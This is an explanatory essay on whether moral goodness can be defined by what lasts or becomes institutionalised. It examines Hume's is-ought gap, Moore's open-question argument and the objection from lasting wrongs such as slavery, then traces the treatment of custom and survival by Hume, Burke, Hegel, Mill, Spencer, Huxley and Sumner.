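# Can Moral Value Be Defined by What Lasts or Becomes Institutionalised?

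## The claim, the is-ought objection and the problem of lasting wrongs

A persistence standard is any view that ties the goodness of a practice or an ideal to its lasting, spreading or becoming institutionalised. Such views have a long history. Lawyers have treated long usage as a source of right, some evolutionary thinkers of the late nineteenth century took survival as the measure of good conduct, and the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce asked which ideals a person could go on pursuing indefinitely. These views appeal partly because they make value something people can investigate. Historians can check whether a custom has lasted three centuries, and two people who disagree about nearly everything in ethics can still agree on the answer.

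Critics raise two main objections. The first is logical and rests on the is-ought gap, the claim that premises stating only facts never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. The second is moral and points to lasting wrongs such as slavery, which persisted for thousands of years and had legal backing in many places. People often treat these as one objection. They also conflate several different claims about lasting, which makes it hard to say what either objection refutes.

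### Four claims about lasting

The boldest claim is that to be good is, by definition, to last. On this reading, historians who show that a custom endured have also shown that it was good, and no further question about its merit remains.

A more modest claim is that lasting is evidence of goodness, as smoke is evidence of fire. On this view, goodness is something else, perhaps human welfare or justice, and good practices last more often than bad ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often they last. If 60% of good practices and 50% of bad ones survive a century, someone who began with even odds that a practice was good should move only to about 55% on learning that it had survived. Knowing the two rates also requires a way to tell good practices from bad that does not rely on how long they lasted.

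A practice that has lasted might instead deserve the benefit of the doubt. Under this presumption, only those who want to abolish an old custom have to give a reason. Someone can accept the rule without believing that old customs are usually good, for instance because abolishing the wrong one is harmful and hard to reverse. Similarly, a court can keep a footpath open because villagers have walked it for decades, without ruling that it is a good footpath.

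Finally, an ideal that nobody can sustain cannot be an ultimate ideal, meaning one that people hold for its own sake and not as a means to something further. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the fact that a practice has lasted a thousand years does not show that it is an ultimate ideal, only that it has not been ruled out.

### Hume's passage and the missing premise

The usual source for the is-ought objection is David Hume's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section that opens Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Most of the section argues that people feel moral distinctions rather than reason their way to them. Hume writes that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you find passions, motives and thoughts, but no vice until you notice your own disapproval. He also points out that nobody blames a sapling that overtops and kills the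 oak it grew from, even though it stands in the same relation to its parent as a person who murders theirs.

Hume ends by observing that in every system of morality he has met, the author reasons for some time in the ordinary way about God or human affairs, in sentences that say what is and is not. Then, without warning, every sentence contains an "ought". Hume wants the author to explain how sentences of the second kind could follow from sentences of the first, when the two kinds have nothing in common. In a footnote to the same section, more directly relevant to custom, he asks whether an exception to a general rule is always criminal merely because it is an exception.

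Mid-twentieth-century philosophers such as R. M. Hare read the passage as dividing statements of fact from value judgements, which on their view state nothing and work more like orders. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, argues for something narrower. On his reading Hume makes a strictly logical point, that nothing comes out of a valid deduction that did not go in. Ralph Cudworth before Hume and Thomas Reid after him accepted the same point, and neither thought that moral judgements were orders. Pigden's illustration is theological. "God commands that I do X" does not entail "I ought to do X" until someone adds "if God commands that I do X, then I ought to do X", and that addition looks like a moral principle. The case of lasting has the same shape:

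1. "Slavery lasted, so slavery is good" is invalid. A person can accept the premise and deny the conclusion without contradiction.
2. Adding the premise "to be good is to last" makes the argument valid.
3. The added premise is a claim about goodness. Evidence about how long slavery lasted does nothing to support it.
4. The dispute therefore moves from the inference to the definition.

Step 4 limits what Hume's point can show. Pigden defines naturalism as the view that there are moral truths but no peculiarly moral facts or properties over and above the natural ones. He argues that a naturalist who has a definition of goodness can use it as a premise without any logical error. His *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* (2010) says more bluntly that the rule against deriving "ought" from "is" neither refutes naturalism nor supports the view that moral judgements lack truth-value. Someone who objects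 to a persistence standard only by citing Hume has therefore asked for a missing premise without showing that it is false.

### Prior's counterexamples and Russell's repair

The logician Arthur Prior defended a barrier at step 1 in 1949 but changed his mind in Prior (1960), *The autonomy of ethics*. His best-known example starts from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because a true statement entails any either/or statement that includes it as an option. If this either/or statement is a moral one, Prior has derived a moral conclusion from a fact about tea. If it is not, he can combine it with another non-moral statement, "tea-drinking is not common in England", and the two together entail the moral conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

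Almost everyone who sees this argument suspects a trick. Pigden illustrates why by replacing "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs". The first inference is just as valid, but nobody would say they had learned something about hedgehogs from a fact about tea. Brown (2015), in *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, traces the problem to how we classify premises. "You are either a genius or an idiot" is not offensive, and neither is "you are no genius", but saying both is. Similarly, two premises can each lack moral content but have some when combined. Brown concludes that the barrier holds if we judge premises together but fails if we judge them one by one.

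Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022) offers the fullest recent repair. Her model is a set of possible worlds, one of which is actual and some of which are marked as ideal. Something ought to be the case if it holds in every ideal world. A sentence is normative if it can be turned from true to false by changing only which worlds are marked as ideal, with all the facts kept fixed, and descriptive otherwise.

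The proof starts from a case where some descriptive premises are true and re-marking the worlds would make a normative conclusion false. Re-marking cannot affect the premises, so they stay true while the conclusion becomes false, which makes the inference invalid. Russell includes one exception in the theorem as an "unless" clause. The inference may be valid when the truth of the premises guarantees that no re-marking could make the conclusion false.

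Prior's first inference falls under the exception, because once tea-drinking is common the either/or statement is true whatever the ideals are. His second does not start from descriptive premises at all, since the truth of the pair together depends on which worlds are ideal. "Slavery lasted, so slavery ought to continue" gets no such help. Mark as ideal some world without slavery, and the premise is still true while the conclusion is false. (Russell's proof concerns "ought"; a version for "good" would need its own account of what varies while the facts stay fixed, though it is hard to see why the result would differ.)

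Her exception allows an inference from a fact about possibility to a conclusion about norms. If something cannot be the case, then it is not the case that it ought to be. This is the contrapositive of "ought implies can". A defender of the necessary condition might hope to use it, but it is too weak for that purpose. An ideal that people can reach for a while and then lose is not impossible, and saying that nobody has a duty to keep it up for ever is different from saying that it is not worth admiring. The same logic also validates an odder inference, from "this is so in every possible world" to "this ought to be so". This doesn't apply to any human institution, however long it has lasted, because a world without it is possible.

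Russell's 2023 book, *Barriers to entailment*, argues that the case for Hume's barrier is as strong as the case for several barriers that few philosophers dispute, such as the one between premises about the past and conclusions about the future. Reviewing the book, Pigden (2025) argues that Russell's proof gives no support to the idea that value claims are not factual, since nobody thinks that statements about the future lack a truth-value merely because the past does not entail them. A persistence standard could be consistent with all of this logic, provided its defender can justify defining moral value by persistence.

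### Moore's question about the definition

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that nobody could justify a definition of that kind. He wrote that, for any proposed definition of "good", we can ask whether the thing it describes is itself good. His example is the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". If that were right, the question "Is it good to desire to desire A?" would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?", and nobody who asks the first question has anything so complicated in mind. According to this open-question argument, if it remains a real question whether something with a given natural property is good, that property is not what "good" means.

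Defining "good" as "lasting" meets the same objection as defining it by desire. If the two words meant the same thing, asking "this custom has lasted, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking "this custom has lasted, but has it lasted?" Yet reformers and defenders of old customs have seriously debated the first question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that the question also stays open for "more evolved", and that Henry Sidgwick had already used the argument in passing against Herbert Spencer, whom Moore later attacked at length.

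Moore conceded that what we desire to desire may always be good, a point that people who cite him tend to leave out. He argued that being good and being something we desire to desire are different notions, but he left open whether the same things always fall under both. Likewise, lasting and goodness could always go together, and "good" would still not mean "lasting".

The best-known reply is that an open question shows two expressions differ in meaning, but expressions with different meanings can still refer to the same thing. In 1780 a person could know what the word "water" meant and still doubt that water was a compound of two gases, yet water is H2O. Perhaps goodness and persistence are one property in the same way. Pigden names Gilbert Harman and Hilary Putnam among the philosophers who had suggested identities of this sort. He thinks that Moore's step from an indefinable word to an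 unanalysable property needs "a naive and dubious Platonism".

The reply shows that Moore's argument does not prove such an identity impossible, but it gives no reason to believe this particular one. Chemists accepted that water is H2O because that composition explained how water behaves and because sample after sample matched. Anyone who identifies goodness with persistence needs a comparable case, and the obvious samples to check are practices whose moral standing is especially clear. Slavery persisted and was plainly wrong, so it seems to refute the identity, much as a sample of H2O that plainly was not water would have refuted the chemical one.

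### The objection from institutionalised wrongs

This is the second complaint, and it concerns verdicts. The objection from institutionalised wrongs is that a persistence standard implies the goodness of any wrong that lasted or became law. Against the definition it runs as follows:

1. If to be good is to last or to become institutionalised, then every practice that did so was good.
2. Slavery lasted, and it became institutionalised.
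3. Slavery was not good.
4. So to be good is not to last or to become institutionalised.

Premise 3 is openly moral, so the argument does not derive an "ought" from an "is" or depend on there being a gap between them. The objection would stand even if someone closed the gap, as John Searle claimed in 1964 to have done with the case of a promise. A valid proof that slavery was good would persuade most people that one of its premises was false. A persistence standard that happened to give every verdict correctly would escape this objection, but its defender would still have to answer Hume by giving a reason for the definition.

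A defender can reject premise 2 by saying that slavery did not last, since no state now upholds it as a legal institution. This reply depends on how long a practice must survive to count as lasting. Slavery easily qualifies if a few centuries are enough, and if the practice must survive for ever, nothing has qualified yet, including the practices the defender wants to praise. The defender can also reject premise 3, but would then have to say that slavery was good while it lasted.

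Another reply distinguishes evaluation, which is judging a state of affairs, practice or ideal as good or bad, from guidance, which is telling an agent what to do in a situation. A woman who thinks her town's bus service is dreadful can still tell a friend to take the 8:15 bus to reach the hospital by nine, without contradicting herself. Moore opened the preface to *Principia Ethica* by blaming most disagreement in ethics on people who try to answer a question before finding out which question it is. Some defenders of persistence say that their critics have done this, because the standard is for evaluating ideals over the long run and doesn't imply that anyone should keep slaves. But Premise 3 is itself an evaluation, so a defender who treats guidance as a separate matter still has to say whether slavery was good.

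### Which objection bears on which claim

| Claim | Is-ought gap | Open-question argument | Institutionalised wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition: to be good is to last | Shows that the definition needs its own defence | Refutes it as a claim about meaning, but not as an identity like water and H2O | Refutes it with a single clear case |
| Evidence: lasting is a sign of goodness | Rules out proof, but not probable inference | No bearing | Weakens it with each further case |
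| Presumption: lasting earns the benefit of the doubt | Shows that it needs a premise about who must argue | No bearing | Rebuts the presumption in the particular case |
| Necessary condition: no ultimate ideal is unsustainable | Shows that it needs a premise linking the two | No bearing, unless it is a claim about what "ultimate ideal" means | No bearing |

The claim that lasting is evidence of moral value withstands the logical objection better than the historical one. *in defense of the gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws on Russell's work, suggests that her barrier leaves those who believe in moral facts with abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Someone who treats lasting as evidence needs nothing stronger. But the inference works only if merit explains a practice's survival better than the alternatives do, and practices can also last through force or inertia.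 Survival can even count against something. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) urged philosophers to drop the moral sense of "ought" if they could, because she thought it had survived from an earlier conception of ethics that people no longer generally held.

The problem with the presumption is who bears the burden of proof. Anyone who accepts that there is an overwhelming case against slavery will say that this case rebuts the presumption, so the claim doesn't imply that slavery was good. But the practice continues while people argue about it, and those with the most reason to object may have no standing to speak. A rule that makes the enslaved prove their case in slaveholders' courts is open to moral criticism even if they would eventually win.

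The claim that lasting is necessary for moral value avoids the objection from institutionalised wrongs, because it does not imply that anything is good because it lasts. It has difficulty instead with good things that did not last. If stronger neighbours overran a just community within a generation, the community failed to sustain itself, but it is hard to see how its defeat counts against its ideals. Anyone who defends this claim has to say which failures to last count against an ideal and which are only bad luck.

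## Custom and long usage as grounds of right, from Hume to Mill (1739 to 1869)

Hume complained about writers who slide from "is" to "ought", but he also believed customs create obligations. In the same book of the *Treatise* he argued that a farmer owns a field, a debtor owes a sum and a king has a right to rule only because people have settled into certain practices. These views are consistent because Hume thought something other than the age of those practices made them worth keeping.

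### Property and promises as conventions

Hume's *Of the origin of justice and property* separates the question of how people came to have rules of justice from the question of why they regard keeping those rules as a virtue. His answer to the first is convention, a regularity people follow because they expect others to follow it. Most people are generous only to family and friends, and the goods that others can carry off are scarce. Everyone therefore gains if everyone leaves other people's possessions alone, and each person is willing to do so as long as the rest do. Two men rowing a boat likewise keep time without having promised each other anything. The rule about possessions develops slowly, as people discover the trouble that breaking it causes. Hume thinks it makes no sense to say that anyone owns anything until that rule exists.

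In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume gives promising a similar history. He imagines two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose their harvests. People solve this problem with a form of words. Anyone who says "I promise" and then defaults loses the trust of others, so the speaker has a reason to perform. The words seem to create a duty, which Hume compares to transubstantiation, though he says that promising, unlike transubstantiation, serves a public interest.

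He supports this by comparing two promises made out of fear. A badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee has to pay it, but a man who promises money to a robber does not. Hume thinks only the public interest explains why we treat the two promises differently.

People set up the rules out of self-interest, but they consider it virtuous to follow them because they sympathise with everyone the rules benefit. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume adds that sympathy needs correcting, because we feel more for neighbours than for strangers. We could not talk to one another about character without adopting "steady and general points of view", and a judicious spectator who adopts them approves equally of the same qualities in China and in England. This spectator considers whether a quality tends to the good of mankind, not how old a practice is. Hume's later essay *Of Justice*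 goes further and makes the beneficial consequences of justice the sole foundation of its merit.

### How time makes a title

Prescription is the legal term for gaining a right through long possession. Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property*, defends it on the ground that nobody can trace every possession back to its first owner. He observes that fifty years of occupation can change who owns a field without changing the field itself. He concludes that property comes from people's sentiments, the only thing time affects here, and is not a real quality of objects. He also rejects the cruder rule that whoever holds a thing now should keep it. That rule might help people founding a society, but afterwards it would prevent restitution and reward every injustice.

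These conventions can still give someone a title to what nobody should own. Hume thinks that people also come to own whatever is closely connected with their existing property, such as garden produce, newborn calves and "the work of our slaves". The last example accurately describes what eighteenth-century law treated as property, and Hume does not comment on it. Any moral complaint has to come from the general point of view, which considers the slave as well as the owner. Hume did make such a complaint about ancient slavery in a 1752 essay, calling it more cruel than any political subjection.

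Hume gives his fullest account of how time creates a right to rule in *Of the objects of allegiance*. Almost every royal family or republic, he says, began in usurpation or rebellion, and "Time alone gives solidity to their right". Interest makes people generally willing to obey some government, and custom directs that willingness towards a particular one. A man soon feels entitled to a horse he possesses, but a new government may need a century to gain acceptance. Time can also strengthen a ruler's title retroactively. Hugh Capet, who took the French throne in 987, counts as a more lawful ruler than Oliver Cromwell because Capet's descendants kept the throne.

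This is better read as an account of how people settle on a ruler. As a theory of merit it would be absurd, since nothing that Capet's descendants did could improve his conduct. Hume thinks a nation needs a fixed succession much more than it needs any particular one, so a rule that picks out an established ruler is useful even if the reasons for the choice are trivial. The rule's authority is limited by the same usefulness, because government loses all claim to obedience once it stops serving mutual advantage and security. Long possession combined with the other titles is decisive only where the public good does not evidently demand a change.

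Of the four claims about lasting, Hume therefore holds the presumption, and he applies it to who owns what and who rules. Readers have often complained that he explains why people feel bound to obey without showing that they are bound. He would reply that an obligation consists in approval from the general point of view, so he has no further fact to show. But familiarity is not that kind of approval. In his essay on the original contract, Hume remarks that most people no more ask about the origin of their obedience than about the cause of gravity. Such people have not judged whether their government serves them.

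Hume would also have struggled to accept that an ideal must be able to sustain itself. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", he writes, and we still admire a person whom bad luck has put in a dungeon, where the virtue helps nobody. The same reasoning applies to a just community that stronger neighbours have overrun.

### Burke on prescription and inherited knowledge

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the House of Commons, applied prescription to the whole British constitution. In a speech of 1782 against changing how the Commons was elected, he called prescription "the most solid of all titles", to government as well as to property. He said that the constitution's sole authority was that it had existed time out of mind. Authority is the right to rule, and a mediocre government can have it, so this claim does not define good government as government that lasts. When Burke turned to merit,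 he spoke of a presumption in favour of any settled scheme of government over an untried project, if a nation had long existed and flourished under it. A nation's mere survival under a government would be much weaker support for it.

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke used the doctrine of prescription against the National Assembly, which had taken over the lands of the Catholic Church. He argued that if legislators can cancel a centuries-old title because they dislike its origin or its owner, no title is safe. This argument did not require him to show that the bishops had used the land well.

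Burke's argument about knowledge is more ambitious. The effects of a political arrangement can take decades to appear, and a measure that does harm at first may do good later. No single person lives long enough to see many such effects. But over several generations, people who noticed some of them will have repaired the arrangement, usually without recording their reasons. A reformer's failure to see the point of an old custom is therefore weak evidence that it has none. Burke compared each person's reason to a small private stock of capital, and thought people would do better to draw on the common bank of nations and ages. Friedrich Hayek, the twentieth-century economist, later rebuilt this argument around competition between groups with different rules.

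Burke's argument holds only if the people affected by an institution can repair it. Villagers who find a footpath inconvenient can move it, so the path they use after a century probably suits them. Slaves could not change the rules of a plantation. Two centuries of repairs by planters would accumulate much knowledge about keeping a plantation profitable and its workers under control, but very little about whether anyone should run one. The inherited rules may therefore reflect more knowledge than any one planter has and still be no better for the slaves.

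Burke presumed in favour of long-standing institutions, and supported this by treating their survival as evidence in their favour, at least when a nation had done well under them. But he thought old practices could still be wrong, and he judged particular laws by their justice. In 1780 he drafted a code to regulate the slave trade and slavery, aiming to end both eventually. In an unfinished tract against the laws that restricted Catholics in Ireland, some of which had been in force for more than half a century, he wrote that law has only two foundations, equity and utility.

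### Hegel on the actual and the merely existing

Burke left it unclear how to tell which features of an old institution are wise and which are accidental. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought that people could use reason to do this. The last and longest part of his *Philosophy of Right* (1820) concerns what he called ethical life, the duties and attitudes people have as members of a family, a society of trades and markets, and a state. In his view, a man can know from conscience that he should do good, but not what his duties are. He learns most of them by being a father, a judge or a member of a trade. These institutions deserve his loyalty if they make him free, and they can do so only if he can recognise their laws as rational and still pursue his own aims.

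Hegel's justification of the state does not rely on long usage. In his section on the state, he lists several accounts of how states began, including patriarchal rule, fear, trust, contract and custom, and sets them all aside as irrelevant to what a state essentially is.

Even so, many readers have taken Hegel to hold the boldest persistence standard, because of a sentence in the Preface: "What is rational is actual; and what is actual is rational". The critic Rudolf Haym, writing in 1857, read it as an endorsement of the Prussian state, which employed Hegel. That reading depends on taking "actual" to mean "existing". T. M. Knox, in the notes to his English translation, points out that Hegel distinguished sharply between *wirklich* (actual) and *real*, and Knox used separate English words for them. Hegel answered his critics in the 1827 edition of his *Encyclopaedia*. He wrote that much of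 what exists is accidental, and that anyone can see plenty of things that are not as they should be. In his sense, something is actual only so far as it fulfils its rational nature, so a bad state, like a sick body, exists but is not fully actual.

Stern argues in *Hegel's Doppelsatz* (2006) that the sentence commits philosophers to looking for reason in the world, without endorsing or condemning existing institutions. This reading fits a footnote elsewhere in the Preface, where Hegel contrasts laws of nature, which hold whatever we think of them, with laws of right, which people make. In laws of right, "a thing is not valid because it is", since everyone who lives under such a law demands that it meet a standard. Hegel wanted a science of right because he did not think that private feeling could supply this standard.

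In Section 3 of the book, Hegel makes the point against legal historians, in particular Gustav Hugo, who had written on Roman law. Hegel argues that a rule may be wrong and irrational even if a historian can show that it followed consistently from the circumstances and institutions of its time. His example is the Roman father's legal power over his children. He adds that a historical defence can backfire. If monasteries are justified because monks cultivated wasteland and copied manuscripts, they become superfluous once other people farm the land and print the books.

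Hegel thereby avoids calling every lasting wrong good, but only because an institution's lasting no longer shows that it is good. An institution counts as actual because it is rational, and we have to find out in some other way whether it is rational. Hegel keeps only the necessary condition from the persistence standard. He dismissed ideals so weak that they ought to exist but never do, and he thought that a rational ideal would take shape in institutions.

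Slavery was an awkward case for his position. According to students' notes from his lectures, he placed slavery in a world where a wrong is still right, and said that the wrong is valid at that stage. He also said in the same lectures that the slave has an absolute right to become free. The two remarks are consistent if "valid" means only that the institution had legal force and a place in historical development, but in that sense its validity is no argument in its favour.

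### Mill's conditions for treating custom as evidence

In the first chapter of *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked when long usage gives any support to a practice. He was arguing against the legal subordination of women to men, which nearly all of human history seemed to support.

Mill began by objecting to how people assigned the burden of proof. In a murder trial the accuser has to prove guilt, and in politics those who want to restrict someone's liberty normally have to justify the restriction. Defenders of male authority wanted to restrict half of humanity, yet they expected their opponents to prove the case against it. Mill accepted the burden anyway, agreeing to treat custom as conclusive unless he could show that it existed for reasons other than its soundness. He compared this to accepting a judge's verdict unless he could show that someone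 had tampered with the judge.

He allowed that the generality of a practice is sometimes a strong presumption in its favour, under two conditions:

1. People adopted the practice, or later kept it up, as a means to a good end.
2. They relied on experience of how best to reach that end. In the clearest case, they had tried the alternatives and compared them.

Even if a practice meets both conditions, that is only some evidence that it was the best one when people adopted it. The reasons for it may have since disappeared, as Hegel's example of the monasteries illustrates.

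Mill argues that the long history of women's subjection would count in its favour only if societies had tried government by women, equality and various mixtures, and had concluded from the results that male rule made both sexes happiest. Nobody ever ran such a trial, he says, so the belief that male rule is best rests on theory alone. Nor did anyone adopt male rule for the good of humanity. It began because men were stronger, and from the earliest times each woman was under the control of some man. Law then turned this physical fact into a legal right. Slavery had developed in the same way, when masters who had relied on their own force agreed to protect one another's possessions, including their slaves.

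A defender could concede this origin and still argue that male authority must suit human nature, since it had outlived slavery and absolute monarchy in much of Europe. Mill answers that we should expect it to last longest whether or not it is just. Many absolute monarchies survived for centuries even though they benefited one man at nearly everyone else's expense, while male authority gives every man power over the people closest to him. Each woman lives under the eye of one of her rulers, has little chance to combine with other women, and is taught throughout her education that submission is her proper character. If an arrangement with this much support would survive 95 times in 100 whether it was just or unjust, its survival is not evidence that it is just.

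Women's apparent consent to their subordination doesn't make its long history evidence that it is right. Thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote, and Mill thought many more would have complained if their upbringing had not taught them to keep quiet. He also observed that people under an old power first protest against its abuses and only later against the power itself.

This removes a reason for thinking the system good, but Mill says he has not yet shown it to be wrong, since an arrangement that began in force could turn out to be useful. His positive case draws partly on earlier limits on who could enter a trade. Governments and guilds had imposed them for centuries, and had finally let people choose for themselves because the limits worked badly. Apart from royalty, barring women from most occupations by birth was the last exception to that freedom.

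The Royal Navy's custom of issuing lemon juice meets Mill's conditions. In 1747 the ship's surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered much faster than the rest. The Admiralty ordered a general issue of lemon juice in 1795, and scurvy became rare in the fleet. A captain in 1820 could not have explained why the juice worked, since nobody had yet discovered vitamin C, but he had good reason to trust the custom. Mill warned that the reasons for a practice can lapse, as they later did here. In the 1860s the navy changed to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy broke out on its Arctic expedition of 1875–76.

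Lind's trial could settle which remedy to use because everyone already agreed that sailors' health was worth protecting. A planter could have compared ways of running a plantation just as carefully, and the method that lasted would have been good evidence of how to profit from slaves. Mill excludes such cases by requiring a good end, but we can't learn which ends are good from either the comparison or the years of use. He therefore accepts that a practice's survival can be evidence only that it is an effective means to an end whose value we have established in some other way.

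## Survival as the measure of good conduct, 1879 to 1906

Mill's test of custom left open which ends are good. Ten years later, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer looked to biology for an answer. He believed that moral rules were losing their authority as divine commands, and that it would be disastrous if the old code died out before a fitter one could replace it. He wanted to give the new code a scientific basis.

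### Spencer on more and less evolved conduct

Spencer defines conduct as acts adjusted to ends, which excludes the movements of an epileptic in a fit. Conduct evolves as the adjustment improves. A single-celled creature swims at random and usually starves or gets eaten within hours. A cuttlefish lives much longer because it hunts and hides in a cloud of ink. But an oyster, safe in its shell, may outlive the cuttlefish while doing very little. Spencer therefore measures life by multiplying its length by its breadth, meaning the amount of activity that goes on at once.

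He then extends the measure to offspring and other creatures. A hawk feeds its young by killing small birds, so its conduct is imperfectly evolved, however well it hunts. Conduct can reach the limit of its evolution only in permanently peaceful societies, where people pursue their ends without obstructing one another and also help one another.

Spencer judges conduct by how much life it sustains, not by how long it has lasted. He ranks oysters below cuttlefish, although oysters have existed for more than 200 million years. A slaveholder achieves his ends by preventing his slaves from achieving theirs, so his conduct is poorly evolved however long slavery has lasted. Spencer can therefore answer the objection from institutionalised wrongs, but only because he uses this measure. The peaceful society at the end of his scale was also a projection, and many of the states that had survived until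 1879 had done so by conquering their neighbours.

### Where pleasure comes in

Spencer's third chapter, *Good and Bad Conduct*, connects this scale to ethics. It begins with ordinary uses of the word "good". A good knife cuts and a bad umbrella lets in the rain, so "good" means well adapted to an end. The same is true of a good jump or a good mother. The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. Conduct is more evolved the more fully it sustains life in the agent, the agent's children and other people.
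2. People call conduct good when it sustains life in these ways.
3. So the conduct people call good is the more evolved conduct.
4. Sustaining life is good only if life brings more pleasure than pain.
5. Life does bring more pleasure than pain.
6. So the more evolved conduct really is good.

Spencer introduces step 4 himself and calls it "an assumption of extreme significance". Someone who thinks life is a misfortune ought to blame conduct that prolongs it. Pessimists and optimists disagree about step 5, he says, but both take for granted that the balance of pleasure and pain decides the matter.

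To support step 4, Spencer imagines familiar acts with their effects reversed. He asks whether anyone would condemn assault if cuts and bruises felt pleasant and left people stronger, or praise nursing the sick if it always made their pain worse. These cases show that pain has much to do with why assault is wrong, but other things could also make it wrong. He also imagines a theft that delights its victim. Many people would still object that the thief should have asked.

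The standards of survival and pleasure conflict when a population survives for ever in misery. The population does well by the standard of survival, but Spencer has to say that the conduct that sustains it is bad. Pleasure is therefore what makes conduct good, and survival matters only as a means to pleasure or a sign of it. Elsewhere in the book he gives a reason to treat survival as a sign of pleasure. Animals that enjoyed what harmed them tended to die out, so the survivors mostly enjoy what keeps them alive. That makes it likely that eating is pleasant, but it leaves open whether a society that supports more life is happier.

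### Huxley on the thief and the philanthropist

Other evolutionists doubted that evolution could justify anything. Three years before Spencer's book, in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* (1876), Henry Sidgwick distinguished using a doctrine of evolution to give a probable explanation of the past from using it to justify the past as well. He accepted the doctrine only as an explanation.

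The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, made the same point in his Romanes lecture at Oxford in 1893. He thought moral feelings had probably evolved, but immoral feelings had evolved too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Explaining how both arose gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Huxley also warned against treating "fittest" as a term of praise. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* (1893) quoted his example of a returning ice age, in which the fittest plants would be ever more stunted and humble because such plants could stand the cold. Huxley argued that moral progress in human societies often means resisting the process that selects survivors. For example, a town that feeds people too ill to work keeps alive some whom unrestrained competition would kill.

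This surprised people who had expected Huxley to support evolutionary ethics. Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), said the lecture sounded almost like a recantation, and mentioned that Spencer had replied in a letter to a magazine. An evolutionist can make the obvious reply that sympathy evolved too, so people who care for the sick are not opposing evolution from outside. Huxley accepted this in a note to the lecture. The concession barely weakens his argument, because a gardener is as much a product of nature as the weeds are and still has to decide which plants to pull up.

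Spencer could accept much of this too. On his scale the thief's conduct is less evolved than the philanthropist's, because the thief gains by preventing other people from achieving their ends. Huxley's argument refutes the view that a feeling deserves approval merely because it evolved. Spencer still has to explain why people should prefer conduct further along his scale. He answered that such conduct brings more happiness, which is a claim about what is worth having rather than a finding of biology.

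### Moore's two readings of Spencer

Moore thought that Spencer had never decided what he was claiming. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he distinguished two things Spencer might have meant. Spencer might have treated "more evolved" as a criterion of "better", a sign that happens to accompany it. Or he might have substituted "more evolved" for "better", as if showing that something is more evolved already showed that it is better. Moore called the second move the naturalistic fallacy, and he had already argued against it with the open-question argument.

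Moore's evidence comes from the end of Spencer's second chapter, *The Evolution of Conduct*. There Spencer writes that "conduct gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more co-operative, and he presents this as an implication of the evolution hypothesis. By that point he has argued only that co-operative conduct is more evolved, and he has not yet mentioned pleasure. Moore concludes that Spencer did not notice how much he needed to prove that more evolved conduct is ethically better.

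In Spencer's next chapter, Moore finds a different theory, in which more evolved conduct is better only if life is pleasant on the whole. That would make Spencer a hedonist, someone who thinks only pleasure is good in itself. Moore replies that a surplus of pleasure is not enough for a hedonist. Suppose one way of living supports 1,000 years of life in total, each with one unit more pleasure than pain, and another supports only 200 years, each with ten units more. Life is worth living in both cases, but the second gives twice as much net pleasure, so a hedonist has to choose it even though it contains less life. If Spencer would still choose the first, he must think that quantity of life is valuable in itself.

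Moore reads the passage he quotes fairly, but he is less fair to the book as a whole. He complains that Spencer makes no attempt to prove the missing step, but Spencer points out the assumption himself in the next chapter and tries to prove it. That chapter supports both of the interpretations Moore is undecided between. Spencer says, as a hedonist would, that conduct is good or bad according to whether its total effects are pleasurable or painful, but he also writes as if a surplus of pleasure were enough to justify preserving life. The objection about quantities succeeds only against the second claim.

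Moore was cautious about accusing Spencer of the fallacy. He admitted that Spencer was not the clearest example and named the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau as a better one. He said that readers could not take "better means more evolved" to be Spencer's definite view. He thought Spencer mainly held that pleasure is the sole good and that the direction of evolution is the best guide to getting it. Moore thought someone could hold this view without committing the fallacy about evolution, though he suspected that Spencer had made the same mistake about pleasure by treating "pleasant" as the meaning of "good".

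The direction of evolution has limited use even as a guide. People who rely on it, like anyone who treats lasting as evidence, would need an independent way to tell what is good, and Moore says that once they had one they would hardly need the guide. He allows that evolutionary theory can help show what people can achieve and how, but he denies that evolution in Spencer's sense is a law of nature. Natural selection is a law, and under different conditions, such as a cooling earth, it could produce decline or human extinction, so someone who trusted the direction of change would then have to call the decline an improvement.

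### Sumner on what the mores make right

In *Folkways*, the Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner (1906) studied how customs come to seem right, without assuming a direction of progress. People try to satisfy their needs, mostly by trial and error, and copy whatever appears to work. Sumner calls the resulting habits folkways, and they become mores when people also believe that they serve the welfare of the society and press one another to conform. Children absorb the mores before they can reason about them, and any standard they later use to judge the mores comes from the mores too. Sumner writes that "in the folkways, whatever is, is right", and he claims in the title of a later chapter that the mores can make anything right and prevent the condemnation of anything.

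"Right" in these sentences means "accepted by the society in question". Saying that burning witches was right in seventeenth-century Germany is like saying that it was legal there. A historian can say so and add, without contradiction, that it was a horrible wrong. On this reading, Sumner's claim is not a moral judgement, so it does not conflict with any moral judgement or support a persistence standard.

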